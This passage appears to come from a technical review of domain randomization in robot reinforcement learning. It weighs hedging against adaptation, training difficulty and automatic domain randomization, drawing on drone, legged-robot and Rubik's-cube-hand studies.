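Drone racing shows the effect most clearly. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to fly a figure-eight course with seven gates as fast as possible. The networks had no memory and chose motor commands from the drone's current motion and the positions of the next gates. The researchers measured the properties of two real drones, one 3-inch and one 5-inch, and randomly varied each property by up to 10%, 20% or 30% during training. They also trained policies without randomization, and a "general" policy on ranges that covered both drones. The table shows the results for the 5-inch drone.

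| Randomization | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Crashes in simulation | Speed on the real drone (m/s) | Real gates passed in 12 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.3 | 2.0% | 7.3 | 8–13 |
| ±10% | 10.5 | 1.5% | 8.7 | 46–47 |
| ±20% | 10.0 | 0.3% | 8.1 | 48–49 |
| ±30% | 8.0 | 0.1% | 7.0 | 41–42 |
| General | 9.1 | 1.2% | 7.8 | 46 |

All the simulated tests used the same drone, so the ±30% policy flew more slowly and crashed less even though its environment had not changed, as we would expect if it were hedging. Poor training could also make a policy slow, but it would probably cause more crashes.

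On the real drone, the policy trained without randomization soon failed. Varying the properties by 10% in training was enough to fix this, and wider ranges reduced the speed. Although the ±20% policy was slower than the ±10% one, it passed slightly more gates, so it must have taken a shorter route. On the 3-inch drone, speed in real flight fell from 7.1 metres per second at ±10% to 6.4 at ±30%.

The general policy doesn't fit the pattern. It trained on a wider spread of thrust, turning power and motor lag than the ±30% policy but was faster in simulation on both drones, possibly because the ±30% policy had to handle badly matched motors. The ±30% policy's training varied each motor's effect on roll by about 200 units either way on the 5-inch drone, while the general policy's training kept the four motors within 50 units of a shared value. If so, the loss in performance depends on which combinations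 of parameters the simulator draws as well as on how wide each range is.

Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the network up to three past states or actions, or the drone's true parameters. Neither change clearly raised the average return. A network that knew the parameters could in principle have flown each drone as well as a policy trained only for that drone. Those single-drone policies earned 99 on the 5-inch model and 79 on the 3-inch one, compared with 77 and 65 for the general policy, so the lack of clear improvement is surprising. The researchers suggest that longer training or different settings might have helped, so some of the general policy's lower return may come from training rather than from hedging.

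### Three reasons for a lower score

Let $V^*(\mu)$ be the best return that any policy could get in environment $\mu$, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy, and $\pi^*$ the best policy of the same kind, with or without memory. The trained policy's average return is then

$$J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}[V^*(\mu)]-\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(\mu)]-J(\pi^*)\big)-\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[V^*(\mu)]$ falls if a wider range adds harder environments. The first bracket is the performance lost from not knowing which environment is present, and the second is the loss from imperfect training.

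In the slippery-floor example, widening the range from grippy floors alone to an even mix lowers the best possible average return from 10 to 7. The best memoryless policy always walks slowly, and it loses another 3 points because it doesn't know the floor. The best policy with memory loses only 0.7. If a policy with memory always walks slowly, it also loses 3 points, and 2.3 of them are due to a training failure.

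Some sampled environments may be impossible for any policy. In an example from *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, a cart has to hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with only half the cart's weight, no policy can hold it on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. If slope angles were drawn uniformly from flat to vertical, two thirds of the episodes would be impossible, and the average would be low because of those episodes, not because the policy was cautious.

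Comparing training scores doesn't separate these causes. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed physics and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. Return during training was 428 with fixed physics and 398 with randomization, and the researchers describe the lower return as more conservative learning. On 1,000 new episodes with randomized physics, the policy trained with fixed physics earned 440 and the one trained with randomization earned 643.

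The second comparison shows a clear benefit from randomization, since both policies faced the same kind of test. The first is poor evidence that randomization lowers performance. The two policies trained in different environments, and the 30-point gap is less than a quarter of either score's standard deviation. The randomized policy also earned far more in the later test than during training, so its training score probably includes many episodes from before it had learned the task. Testing both policies with fixed physics would have measured any loss directly. The pendulum policy probably had no memory, since the networks used for the paper's other tasks had none.

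Policies trained with randomization can even outperform those trained without it. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested without randomization or noise averaged 2.41 metres per second in one simulated setting, while two policies trained with randomization averaged 2.58 and 2.74. The policy without randomization was slower despite its easier conditions, although each figure comes from a single training run. On the real robot, policies trained without randomization or noise vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

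### Walking robots

Some policies for legged robots transfer well without randomized physics. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues trained a four-legged Laikago robot to walk, trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics, and all three gaits worked on the real robot. The network had no memory, but a separate filter gave it an estimate of the body's speed.

Adding randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the real robot. The researchers interpreted the slowdown as caution, but the robot had little need for it. Without randomization, the real robot could already trot with an extra 10 kilograms on its back and with commands arriving 16 milliseconds late, compared with a normal delay of under 4 milliseconds.

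Xie and colleagues then deliberately worsened the design of a pacing policy by removing its speed estimate. Randomization raised the delay this policy could tolerate in simulation from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it lowered the extra load the policy could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms, and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons, even though mass was among the randomized properties. These loads were well beyond the 20% variation in training, so the policy may not have been less robust within that range. Still, a policy that had only become more careful should not have lost so much stability. Harder training may explain part of the loss.

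The policy that lacked a speed estimate fell sideways on the real robot with or without randomization, because randomization couldn't supply the missing information. Memory might have helped by letting the network estimate the speed, but that would be state estimation rather than adaptation. The researchers advise randomizing only the parameters that cause trouble. When they varied only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, the policy could handle a delay of 32 milliseconds instead of 17.

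A humanoid study suggests that too little randomization can hurt performance as much as too much. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a 100-kilogram robot with three sets of randomization ranges. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between commanded and actual forward speed in simulation, at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second.

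| Range | Friction and link mass | Motor strength | Delay | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 |
| Reference | ±40% | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 |

Although the test used standard conditions, it was still a small transfer problem, because the policies were trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested in another, MuJoCo, whose physics differs. The narrow-range policy probably did poorly because its training had included too little variety for it to handle the change of simulator. Widening the ranges fixed this at first, but then further variety hurt performance more than it helped. The narrow-range policy might well have done best in an unvaried version of Isaac Gym.

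Cha and colleagues attribute the higher error at the wide setting to conservative behaviour. But unlike the drone and Laikago, their robot had memory. A recurrent network condensed its history into 24 numbers, with no fixed limit on how far back it could reach, so the policy could in principle have detected low friction or a heavy body and adjusted. Part of its training rewarded accurate reconstruction of quantities such as body speed and foot contact, which encourages estimating the robot's state more than identifying its environment. The higher error could mean that the policy hedged, that it needed time to identify the physics, or that the same amount of training was no longer enough. The evidence for hedging is weak, because Cha and colleagues report one error figure for each range, and the sideways and turning results hardly changed.

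The paper also has evidence that policies can be robust without losing accuracy. The researchers replaced most of the randomization with joint disturbances, which a random neural network generated in half of the simulated robots. The error fell to 0.134 metres per second. When the physics varied 10% beyond the reference ranges, 98.4% of these robots completed the test, compared with 89.5% of those trained with ordinary randomization.

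### When training is the problem

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that too much variation can make a policy conservative or make the task needlessly hard to learn. Several experiments suggest that it makes the task harder to learn.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared no randomization with four ranges of randomization on 18 simulated tasks, using three standard learning algorithms, all without memory. The narrowest range varied mass by 15%, and the widest ran from 0.5 to 1.8 times the normal mass. They tested every policy in the same two sets of 15 environments, one set close to the standard physics and the other further from it.

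In test environments close to the standard physics, narrow randomization often helped, and widening it further could reduce the gain. In the more distant set, the two widest ranges did not consistently perform best, even though only they fully covered the test environments. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the narrowest range worked well even though every distant test environment lay outside it.

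Hamed and colleagues explain that a wider range is harder to learn and leaves less experience of each region. Even a perfectly trained policy could lose some of these comparisons, because it would maximize its return over the whole range rather than in the test environments. The study's results can't show how much each effect contributed. The study also tested only the best of several training runs, which hides any runs that failed.

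*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) found a similar pattern in a power converter controller. Its network learned by imitating another controller rather than by trial and error. It did best on fixed tests when trained with 30% to 50% of the full randomization range. Beyond 80%, its response to changes could get worse, which the paper attributes to a harder fitting task. Average efficiency was almost the same at every range, so testing only steady operation would not have revealed this decline.

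*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* compares two ways of training policies on a box-pushing task. All the policies saw the five most recent states and actions. Ten policies trained on the full range from the beginning succeeded in 0.02% of simulated episodes across that range and in none of 30 real trials. When the range widened gradually during training, policies of the same kind succeeded 67% of the time across the full range in simulation and 60% of the time on the real robot. A much better policy was therefore possible with the same memory and information, so the first ten failed because of how they were trained, not because the wide range forced a compromise. They failed almost everywhere, so they weren't hedging.

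### Isolating the cost of hedging

To isolate the performance lost to hedging, a study would need at least three policies trained on the same range: one without memory, one with memory, and one given the true parameters. It would also need specialists, each trained in a single environment. The policy given the parameters does not need to compromise between environments, so if it does worse than a specialist in the specialist's own environment, its training has fallen short. If it matches the specialists while the memoryless policy does worse, the gap is probably due to not knowing the environment. The policy with memory then shows how much of that gap adaptation can close.

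The comparison should cover several environments, not just the standard one. In the slippery-floor example, the best policy with memory matches the specialist only on grippy floors, and the best memoryless policy matches it only on slippery ones, so testing on only one type of floor would be misleading.

An informed policy's performance also depends on its training. The drone that received its true parameters showed no clear benefit from them. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* reports that informed policies sometimes did poorly on physics outside the range they had trained on so far. In the same experiments, adding a history sometimes hurt training, and it was particularly useful only when the network that scored the policy's actions also received the true parameters. If the informed policy does no better than the memoryless one, researchers should therefore train both for longer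 before concluding that the environments require no compromise.

### Choosing ranges to limit the cost

Uniform sampling over a wide range can waste training, so some methods choose the environments more selectively. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) illustrated the problem with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a standard value of 13. Landing is harder with a weak engine and impossible below 7.5. A policy trained uniformly on the whole range failed with weak engines, and one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range.

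Engineers rarely know in advance which settings are hard. Active domain randomization therefore trains a second program to propose environments where the policy behaves differently than it does in the standard one. As the policy improves in those environments, its behaviour there becomes harder to distinguish from normal, and the program moves on to others. With the lander, the program sampled engine strengths roughly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines and later on weak ones. The resulting policy performed almost as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range.

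Entropy maximization instead makes the distribution of environments as broad as possible while the policy still succeeds in a set fraction of episodes, usually half. It limits how far the distribution can change at each update, and narrows it again if success falls too low. Requiring 90% success kept the distribution narrower, and the resulting policies generalized less well. On the real box-pushing task, entropy maximization had a 60% success rate, compared with 27% for Akkaya and colleagues' automatic domain randomization, which widens each parameter's range when the policy does well at its edge.

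This method lets the engineer decide how much performance to give up. In its simulated benchmark tasks, an episode succeeded if its return exceeded a threshold of roughly 80% of what a policy trained without randomization earned under standard physics. When the researchers tried three thresholds on a hopping robot, the distribution widened each time until the median return had fallen about as far as the threshold allowed.

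## Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's cube hand

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a policy in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube with one robot hand, a much harder task than pushing a box. They developed automatic domain randomization (ADR) for this task and argued that the policy had learned to adapt to whatever environment it was in.

### What the hand had to learn

A standard program, the Kociemba solver, planned the moves that would solve the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out. Akkaya and colleagues broke every move into two kinds of subgoal. A flip brings another face of the cube to the top, and a rotation gives the top face a quarter turn. This way, the hand did not have to turn the other faces, which is far harder.

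Every 0.08 seconds, the policy received noisy readings of the fingertips' positions, the cube's position and orientation, and the angles of its six faces, but no speeds. It then chose a movement for each of 20 joints. It received a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal and 5 more for reaching it. Dropping the cube brought a penalty of 20 and ended the episode, so a drop resembled the fall on the slippery floor.

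The policy's memory was an LSTM layer with 1,024 units, twice as many as in OpenAI's 2018 block-turning policy. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During that time the researchers improved the simulator, changed ADR itself and redesigned the network. To keep their progress, they trained each redesigned network to imitate the previous one. Because the training procedure kept changing, it can't simply be rerun with and without ADR to compare the results.

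### How ADR changes the ranges

ADR replaces fixed ranges chosen by an engineer with ranges that start at zero width, so training begins in a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. ADR then tests the edges of the ranges one at a time. For each test, it picks a parameter at random, fixes it at the lower or upper edge of its range, and draws the other parameters from their own ranges. It runs one episode and records how many subgoals the policy reaches.

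When an edge has 240 results, the program averages them. If the average is at least 20, the edge moves outwards by one step. If it is 10 or less, the edge moves inwards. Otherwise it stays where it is. The program then clears that edge's results and starts again. About half of all episodes are edge tests. In the rest, the program draws every parameter from its range, and the policy learns from both kinds of episode.

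As an example with invented ranges and scores, suppose that friction varies from 0.90 to 1.10 times its normal value and that each step is 0.02. With friction fixed at 1.10, the policy averages 23 subgoals, so the upper edge moves to 1.12. With friction fixed at 0.90, it averages 14, so the lower edge doesn't move. If the next 240 episodes at 1.12 average 8 subgoals, the upper edge moves back to 1.10.

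In OpenAI's settings, each step changed the size of the cube by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, roughly 50 steps in each direction from the normal width of 5.7.

ADR entropy summarizes how wide the ranges have become. If parameter $i$ runs from $a_i$ to $b_i$ and there are $d$ parameters, the entropy is

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(b_i-a_i),$$

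in nats per dimension, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the invented example, the friction range widens from 0.20 to 0.22. If the only other parameter has a range of width 1, the entropy rises from about −0.80 to −0.76. Doubling every width adds about 0.69. The entropy also depends on the units, since measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 to its logarithm. It is therefore useful for comparing policies from one simulator but says little about policies from different ones.

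ADR can only vary effects that the simulator models. To imitate missing effects, the researchers created a small network with random weights for each episode, mixed its output into the policy's actions, and used it to push on the cube. ADR controlled the strength of both disturbances. In simulated tests, using these random networks worked better than training an opponent to make the policy fail, and the researchers concluded that variety matters more than a strong opponent.

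### Why the researchers expected adaptation

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that a policy with memory, trained on a sufficiently varied set of environments, would learn to adapt during an episode, which they called emergent meta-learning. They reasoned partly that a network of limited size can't memorize a solution for every environment, but the small experiments only partly support this idea. In a footnote to OpenAI's announcement, they added a second premise, that no single robust policy works under all the randomizations.

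This second premise assumes that hedging fails, which is the point at issue. ADR gives it some support. With a hedging policy, ADR would widen the ranges only until the policy's one strategy stopped working at the edges. The policy would then be stuck there at an average of 10 to 20 subgoals out of a possible 50. An adaptive policy could get much more reward, so training would favour adaptation once it found such a policy. But it might never find one, and a sufficiently good hedge might never get stuck.

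### Turning a block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block-turning task from 2018. They gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. The simulated tests all used the manually chosen ranges from 2018, which no ADR policy had trained on directly. The entropy for the policy trained on those ranges is an upper bound.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
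|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | −0.35 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | longer, larger scale | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | longer, larger scale | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The manual policy and the large ADR policy make the cleanest comparison because they had the same network, settings, computing power and training time. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one from each policy, the ADR policy does better about 88% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials. However, the researchers had chosen the manual ranges for the 2018 equipment and had since changed both the hand and the simulator. The comparison therefore shows that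 ADR can replace retuning the ranges by hand, but not how it would compare with freshly tuned ranges.

The other rows are harder to interpret because entropy, real-world success and the amount of training all rise together. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, and the XL and XXL policies were trained with more computing power and for longer. The medium policy had wider randomization ranges than the manual one but about a third of the training, and did only slightly better on the real hand.

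Entropy also partly measures the policy's skill. ADR widens a range only when the policy succeeds at the edge of that range, so a better policy ends up with wider ranges. Entropy would therefore tend to rise with real-world success even if the wider ranges did not improve transfer.

In simulation, the large ADR policy scored almost as well on the manual ranges as the policy given the same amount of training on exactly those ranges. The XXL policy scored higher than both. A policy that had given up much performance to cope with wide ranges should have done clearly worse. But the score counts targets reached, up to 50, and takes little account of speed, so a slow and careful policy could also do well. None of these tests included a memoryless policy trained with ADR, which would have shown how far a policy could get without adapting.

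### Growing ranges and fixed ranges

ADR produces wide ranges and introduces them gradually. To separate these effects, Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges that ADR had reached at the small, medium, large and XL stages and trained a new policy from scratch on each fixed set. Throughout training, they tested these policies in simulation on the manual ranges, alongside one policy that trained with ADR from the start.

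The ADR policy improved much faster than any of the others, and policies trained with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. The researchers suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy that started with very wide ranges would never learn, because it would almost never succeed and so would get no useful reward.

Unlike the real-hand tests, this experiment set the width of the ranges independently of the policy's skill. But it measured progress in simulation, so it leaves open whether a policy trained long enough on fixed, wide ranges would work as well on the real hand.

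### Solving the cube

Each Rubik's cube trial started from the solved state, and the hand had to apply a fixed scramble. This is about as hard as solving a scrambled cube and is easier to set up correctly. The scramble took 43 subgoals, 26 rotations and 17 flips. A trial ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the cube, or spent 128 seconds on one subgoal. Cameras always tracked the cube's position and orientation. In most tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured the face angles.

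| Policy | Source of face angles | ADR entropy | Mean successes | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manual ranges | Sensors | −0.57 or less | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Sensors | 0.47 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 0.48 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI announced a success rate of 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles, based on ten trials with the sensor-equipped cube. When the same policy also had to rely on cameras for the face angles, it completed half the scramble twice and never completed all of it. The 60% is sensitive to the cutoff, which was half the scramble, or 22 successes. Two trials ended on exactly 22 and another on 21.

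The manual policy and the first ADR policy each trained for two weeks at a quarter of the usual scale. The ADR policy averaged about twice as many successes, but neither ever completed more than eight of the 43 subgoals. The large improvement came only after months of further training.

Entropy may explain little of the difference between the two best policies. The XXL policy's ranges were only about 1% wider on average than the XL policy's, yet it averaged 26.8 successes instead of 17.8. Further training could account for the gap, as could chance, since each policy had only ten trials.

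### Gloves, blankets and a toy giraffe

While the hand was working on the cube, the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances, but it could still complete several flips and rotations under each one. The researchers did not count its successes, so the drop in performance is unknown.

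A policy can overcome several of these disturbances without adapting. After a prod, it can just react to the cube's new position, which it gets from the cameras. The glove is a better test because it changes the friction and the shape of the fingers for the whole trial. Still, a policy that succeeds with the glove could have adjusted to it or could have learned a grip that works at almost any friction.

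The policy's recoveries from its own mistakes are similarly ambiguous. When it turned the wrong face, it usually turned the face back and carried on, which requires knowing only the current angles. When it got stuck on a rotation, it often changed its grip after a while and tried again. It may have remembered the failed attempts, or its actions may have varied by chance, like those of the memoryless robot that sometimes pulls a door after pushing it.

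Akkaya and colleagues also had the impression that the policy dropped the cube more often near the start of a trial, presumably because it had not yet identified the cube's physical properties. The ten recorded trials of the best policy on the sensor-equipped cube don't show this pattern. Only one ended before the 13th success, but about three would have if the risk of failure were constant. The researchers tested for adaptation more directly in simulation, by erasing the policy's memory and by training decoders to read it.

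### ADR on other robot hands

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) at NVIDIA used ADR to train a cheaper, four-fingered hand to turn a cube. Training took 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, each simulating thousands of hands at once. At any time, about 40% of the simulated hands were used to test the edges of the randomization ranges. ADR widened the range of the cube's friction from 0.3–0.9 times its normal value to 0.01–1.6 times.

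The researchers tested the ADR policy and a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges on the real hand, running ten trials of each on each of three days. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes, and the manual policy 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. Over all 30 trials the averages were about 25 and 12, but the medians were closer, at 17 and 10. Much of the ADR policy's lead in the average came from a few very long runs, the longest with 112 successes. The manual policy sometimes got stuck with the cube in one position, a problem the ADR policy could overcome. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ranges from the effect of training time, because the ADR policy trained for 60 hours and the manual one for 34.

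Handa and colleagues list several informal observations that bear on OpenAI's results. Policies trained with the same ranges but different random starting points could behave quite differently on the real hand, so a comparison of one policy of each kind, like OpenAI's, may partly reflect which training run happened to transfer well. ADR also tests each edge separately, without accounting for how parameters interact. The ranges it reaches can depend on the order in which they grew, and the policy may improve on one parameter while getting worse on another.

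The researchers also noticed that the ADR policies tended to cage the cube with their fingers and moved a little less naturally than the best manual policy. Caging looks more like hedging than adaptation, since fingers all around a cube help keep it from falling whatever its weight or friction. One drawback was that the fingers hid the cube's markings from the cameras. The researchers didn't test whether caging was a form of hedging, and a policy could cage the cube and still adjust its movements to the friction.

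Later projects kept the name ADR but changed the method. In *DextrAH-RGB*, a system for grasping objects, Singh, Allshire and colleagues (2024) set the final ranges in advance and moved all the parameters towards them together whenever the policy did well enough, so training no longer determined how wide the ranges could go. The researchers gave the policy an LSTM so that it could adapt to the current physics. Their ADR schedule also gradually removed speeds and accelerations from the policy's inputs, so that it would have to use its memory for state estimation too.

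*ADEPT* by Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) uses a version of ADR with 50 levels of difficulty, and moves up a level when the success rate exceeds 40%. Gravity starts at zero, so that objects float, and increases to its normal value. This makes the task harder without adding variety, because by the last level gravity is the same in every episode. Such a schedule can help a policy learn without giving it anything new to adapt to.

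A gradual schedule was not enough for the hardest task, picking up a peg, turning it and inserting it into a hole. Most policies trained from scratch stalled below level 6. Lee and colleagues first trained a policy to move simple shapes into target positions and then retrained it on the peg. On one real robot, a policy guided only by cameras inserted the harder of two pegs in 3 of 10 attempts, and one that also used fingertip touch sensors succeeded in 8. The camera-only policy often reopened its hand after grasping the peg, apparently because it couldn't detect whether it had made contact. It lacked information about the current state, rather than about physical properties that differed between environments.

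Better training can also raise performance at a given level of randomization. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) changed only the random movements that the hand tries during training on the DeXtreme task, making the joints more likely to move together in patterns taken from human hands. In simulated tests at the same ADR entropy, successes rose from 8.8 to 12.3. The new policies also moved through the ADR schedule sooner, which illustrates how entropy can reflect the quality of training. On the real hand, successes rose by 41%.

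For *DexFormer*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a single transformer to grasp objects with 300 variants of three robot hands, using ADR to increase sensor noise and vary gravity. In simulation, a policy that saw its last five observations succeeded 77.5% of the time on hands it had not trained with, compared with 73.0% for one that saw only the current observation. With this history, success rose from 56% to 74% on the standard Allegro hand but fell from 78% to 72% on the standard RAPID hand.

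More memory did not reliably help either. Two recurrent networks, which can in principle remember a whole episode, averaged 59% and 44%, well below the transformer given a single observation. They may have been harder to train. For the real robot, Zhang and colleagues trained a simpler feed-forward network to copy the transformer's behaviour, which succeeded in 20 of 40 grasps on a standard LEAP hand.

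## Tests for adaptation inside the Rubik's cube policy

Akkaya and colleagues looked for adaptation in simulation because trials on the real hand couldn't show whether the Rubik's cube policy inferred what kind of cube it was holding. In simulation, they could erase the policy's memory halfway through a trial, change the physics without warning and repeat the test thousands of times. They also trained small networks, called decoders, to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory.

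"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" tests the policy for "meta-learning", which it defines narrowly. In this sense, a policy is meta-learning if it gathers data during a trial and updates its belief about the dynamics, meaning how likely each next state is after a given action. The paper notes that other fields call this online system identification. The training procedure did not require the policy to do this, and the network's weights stayed fixed during the tests.

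### Wiping the memory, changing the physics and breaking a joint

Each trial used a single kind of subgoal, either flips or quarter turns. The main test consisted of 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips. The researchers disturbed a trial after the 10th flip and again after the 30th in one of three ways: they reset only the policy's memory, redrew all the randomized parameters but kept the memory and the current positions of the hand and cube, or disabled a randomly chosen joint. They recorded how long each flip took and how often the policy failed at it.

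If the policy was learning about its environment, flips should get faster during a trial, slow down after each disturbance and then speed up again. Failures should be most common at the start and just after a disturbance.

The results mostly fitted these predictions. The first flip took longest, and later flips got faster until they settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. After a memory wipe the policy slowed at once and then recovered, but the slowdown was much smaller than at the start of the trial and the failure rate stayed close to zero. Redrawing the physics also slowed the policy and caused more failures than the wipe did. The researchers suggest that the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics.

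In the broken-joint test, Akkaya and colleagues also ran trials with a random joint disabled from the start. Over the 50 flips, the damaged hand became faster and failed less often, but it never did as well as an undamaged one. When a joint broke only after the 10th flip, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but this hand never quite caught up with the one that had been damaged all along. They suggest that the policy may have locked some information into its memory and become less able to revise it, or that the earlier damage may have given the policy at least ten more flips to learn about it. Trials with quarter turns instead of flips gave similar results.

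### Trials that end early

A policy that never adapts can appear to speed up if its slow trials end early. Suppose half of the simulated cubes are easy and take 4 seconds per flip, while the other half are hard and take 8. The policy drops a hard cube on one flip in ten and never drops an easy one. At first, the average flip takes about 6 seconds. After 20 flips, only 12% of the hard cubes are still in the hand, so the average has fallen to 4.4 seconds. The policy still handles every cube as it did at the start.

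Akkaya and colleagues timed only the trials that reached 50 flips, so that every point on their timing curve averages over the same trials. A fall in the curve therefore can't come from hard environments dropping out.

The failure rates don't have this protection, because they have to include the trials that failed. In the example, the policy drops 5% of the cubes on the first flip but only about 1% of those left after 20. A falling failure rate is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, both at the start and after a joint breaks. Trials that lose an important joint will tend to end soon afterwards, leaving those in which the damage matters less.

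Timing only complete trials also makes the two damaged hands harder to compare. A hand with a joint disabled from the start had to complete 50 flips with the damage to be counted, while a hand that lost a joint after the 10th flip had to complete only 40. The first group's complete trials may therefore involve less important joints. The test also disables a joint after the 30th flip. If the first joint stays disabled, a hand in the second group may then have two disabled joints, while the hand it is compared with has only one. Either difference could keep the second group slower even if nothing in its memory had become fixed.

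### Other reasons for slow flips

The first flip is slow partly because the cube starts in a random position, which may be awkward. After ten flips, the hand has usually moved the cube into a better one. Akkaya and colleagues use this to explain why flips are slower at the start of a trial than after a memory wipe. Much of the 1.6-second improvement may therefore come from the cube's position rather than from learning the physics. The slowdown after a wipe is a better measure of how much the policy's memory helped.

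After a wipe, the policy had no memory of the cube's size or friction, yet it almost never dropped a cube it was already holding well. It must have had a way of handling cubes that was safe in most of the environments where it had survived ten flips, as a hedging policy would. The rarity of drops also suggests that the policy's memory did more to speed it up than to prevent drops.

However, wiping the memory erases more than knowledge of the physics. The policy isn't given speeds, so it has to estimate them from earlier readings. The researchers also plotted the activity of the memory units during two minutes of simulated manipulation. Different groups of units were active before a flip and before a rotation, and the same group stayed active for a long time whenever the policy had trouble with a rotation. So the memory also tracks what the hand is doing, and losing that information could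 slow the policy even if it had never learned anything about the cube.

How long the slowdown lasts helps separate these causes. The policy can recover a speed from two readings 0.08 seconds apart, so losing its speed estimates might spoil one movement but shouldn't directly slow the next several flips. Some other information takes longer to recover but isn't about physics. For example, some of the simulated sensor errors stay constant for a whole episode, and a policy could gradually learn to correct for them. Akkaya and colleagues define meta-learning as learning about the dynamics, so this kind of adaptation to a randomized parameter would not meet their definition.

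The extra failures after the parameters are redrawn could come from the physical change itself rather than from outdated information in the policy's memory. If the cube suddenly grows by half a centimetre between the fingers, the old grip no longer fits, and any policy might fumble. Wiping the memory at the moment the physics changes could distinguish the two explanations. If outdated information causes the failures, the wipe should reduce them, since a policy with no information about the physics would do better than one with wrong information. The wipe shouldn't help if the physical change is the cause.

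The steady improvement with a joint disabled from the start is the hardest result to explain without adaptation. A better grip would probably explain only the first few flips, and dropouts can't explain the improvement because the timing curve covers a fixed set of trials. But the hand and cube can store information that the network does not. With a weak finger, the cube might shift around the palm until it reached a position where that finger wasn't needed and then stay there, which would make even a memoryless policy faster.

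*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) demonstrates this kind of external memory in a simple simulated world. An agent sees either a grass or a sand tile, which indicates whether the reward is at the right or left end. One agent stores the cue in its network. Another has no internal memory and uses its own position as a reminder. Watching the agents complete the task doesn't reveal which is which. The analysts had to intervene partway through a run to expose the second agent's method, which generalized poorly.

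Repetition itself may also affect the hand's speed. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined recurrent policies from many tasks and training methods, and found that their memories regularly settled into stable cycles during interaction with the environment. These cycles resemble limit cycles, the repeating patterns to which some physical systems return after a small push. The researchers argue that the cycles stabilize both the memory and the parts of the environment that matter for the task, and suppress irrelevant variation. A hand that performs 50 flips in a row could speed up by settling into such a rhythm and slow down when a disturbance breaks it, without estimating any physical property. However, Li and colleagues also think that the shape of the cycles makes it easier to adapt when conditions change.

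### Reading the cube's size from memory

In the second kind of test, Akkaya and colleagues examined the policy's memory directly. They used a decoder, a network with one layer of 64 units, to judge whether a parameter was above or below its average value. The decoder's input was the sum of the LSTM's two sets of internal values, called hidden states and cell states. The researchers collected these values 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds into simulated trials, and tested the decoder on new environments.

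The decoders for the Rubik's cube policy predicted four parameters: the width of the cube, its mass (36 to 158 grams), gravity (6 to 14 metres per second squared) and the length of a time step (0.05 to 0.13 seconds). At the start of a trial, the decoders did little better than guessing. They soon became over 80% accurate on the cube's width, but reached only 50% to 60% on its mass.

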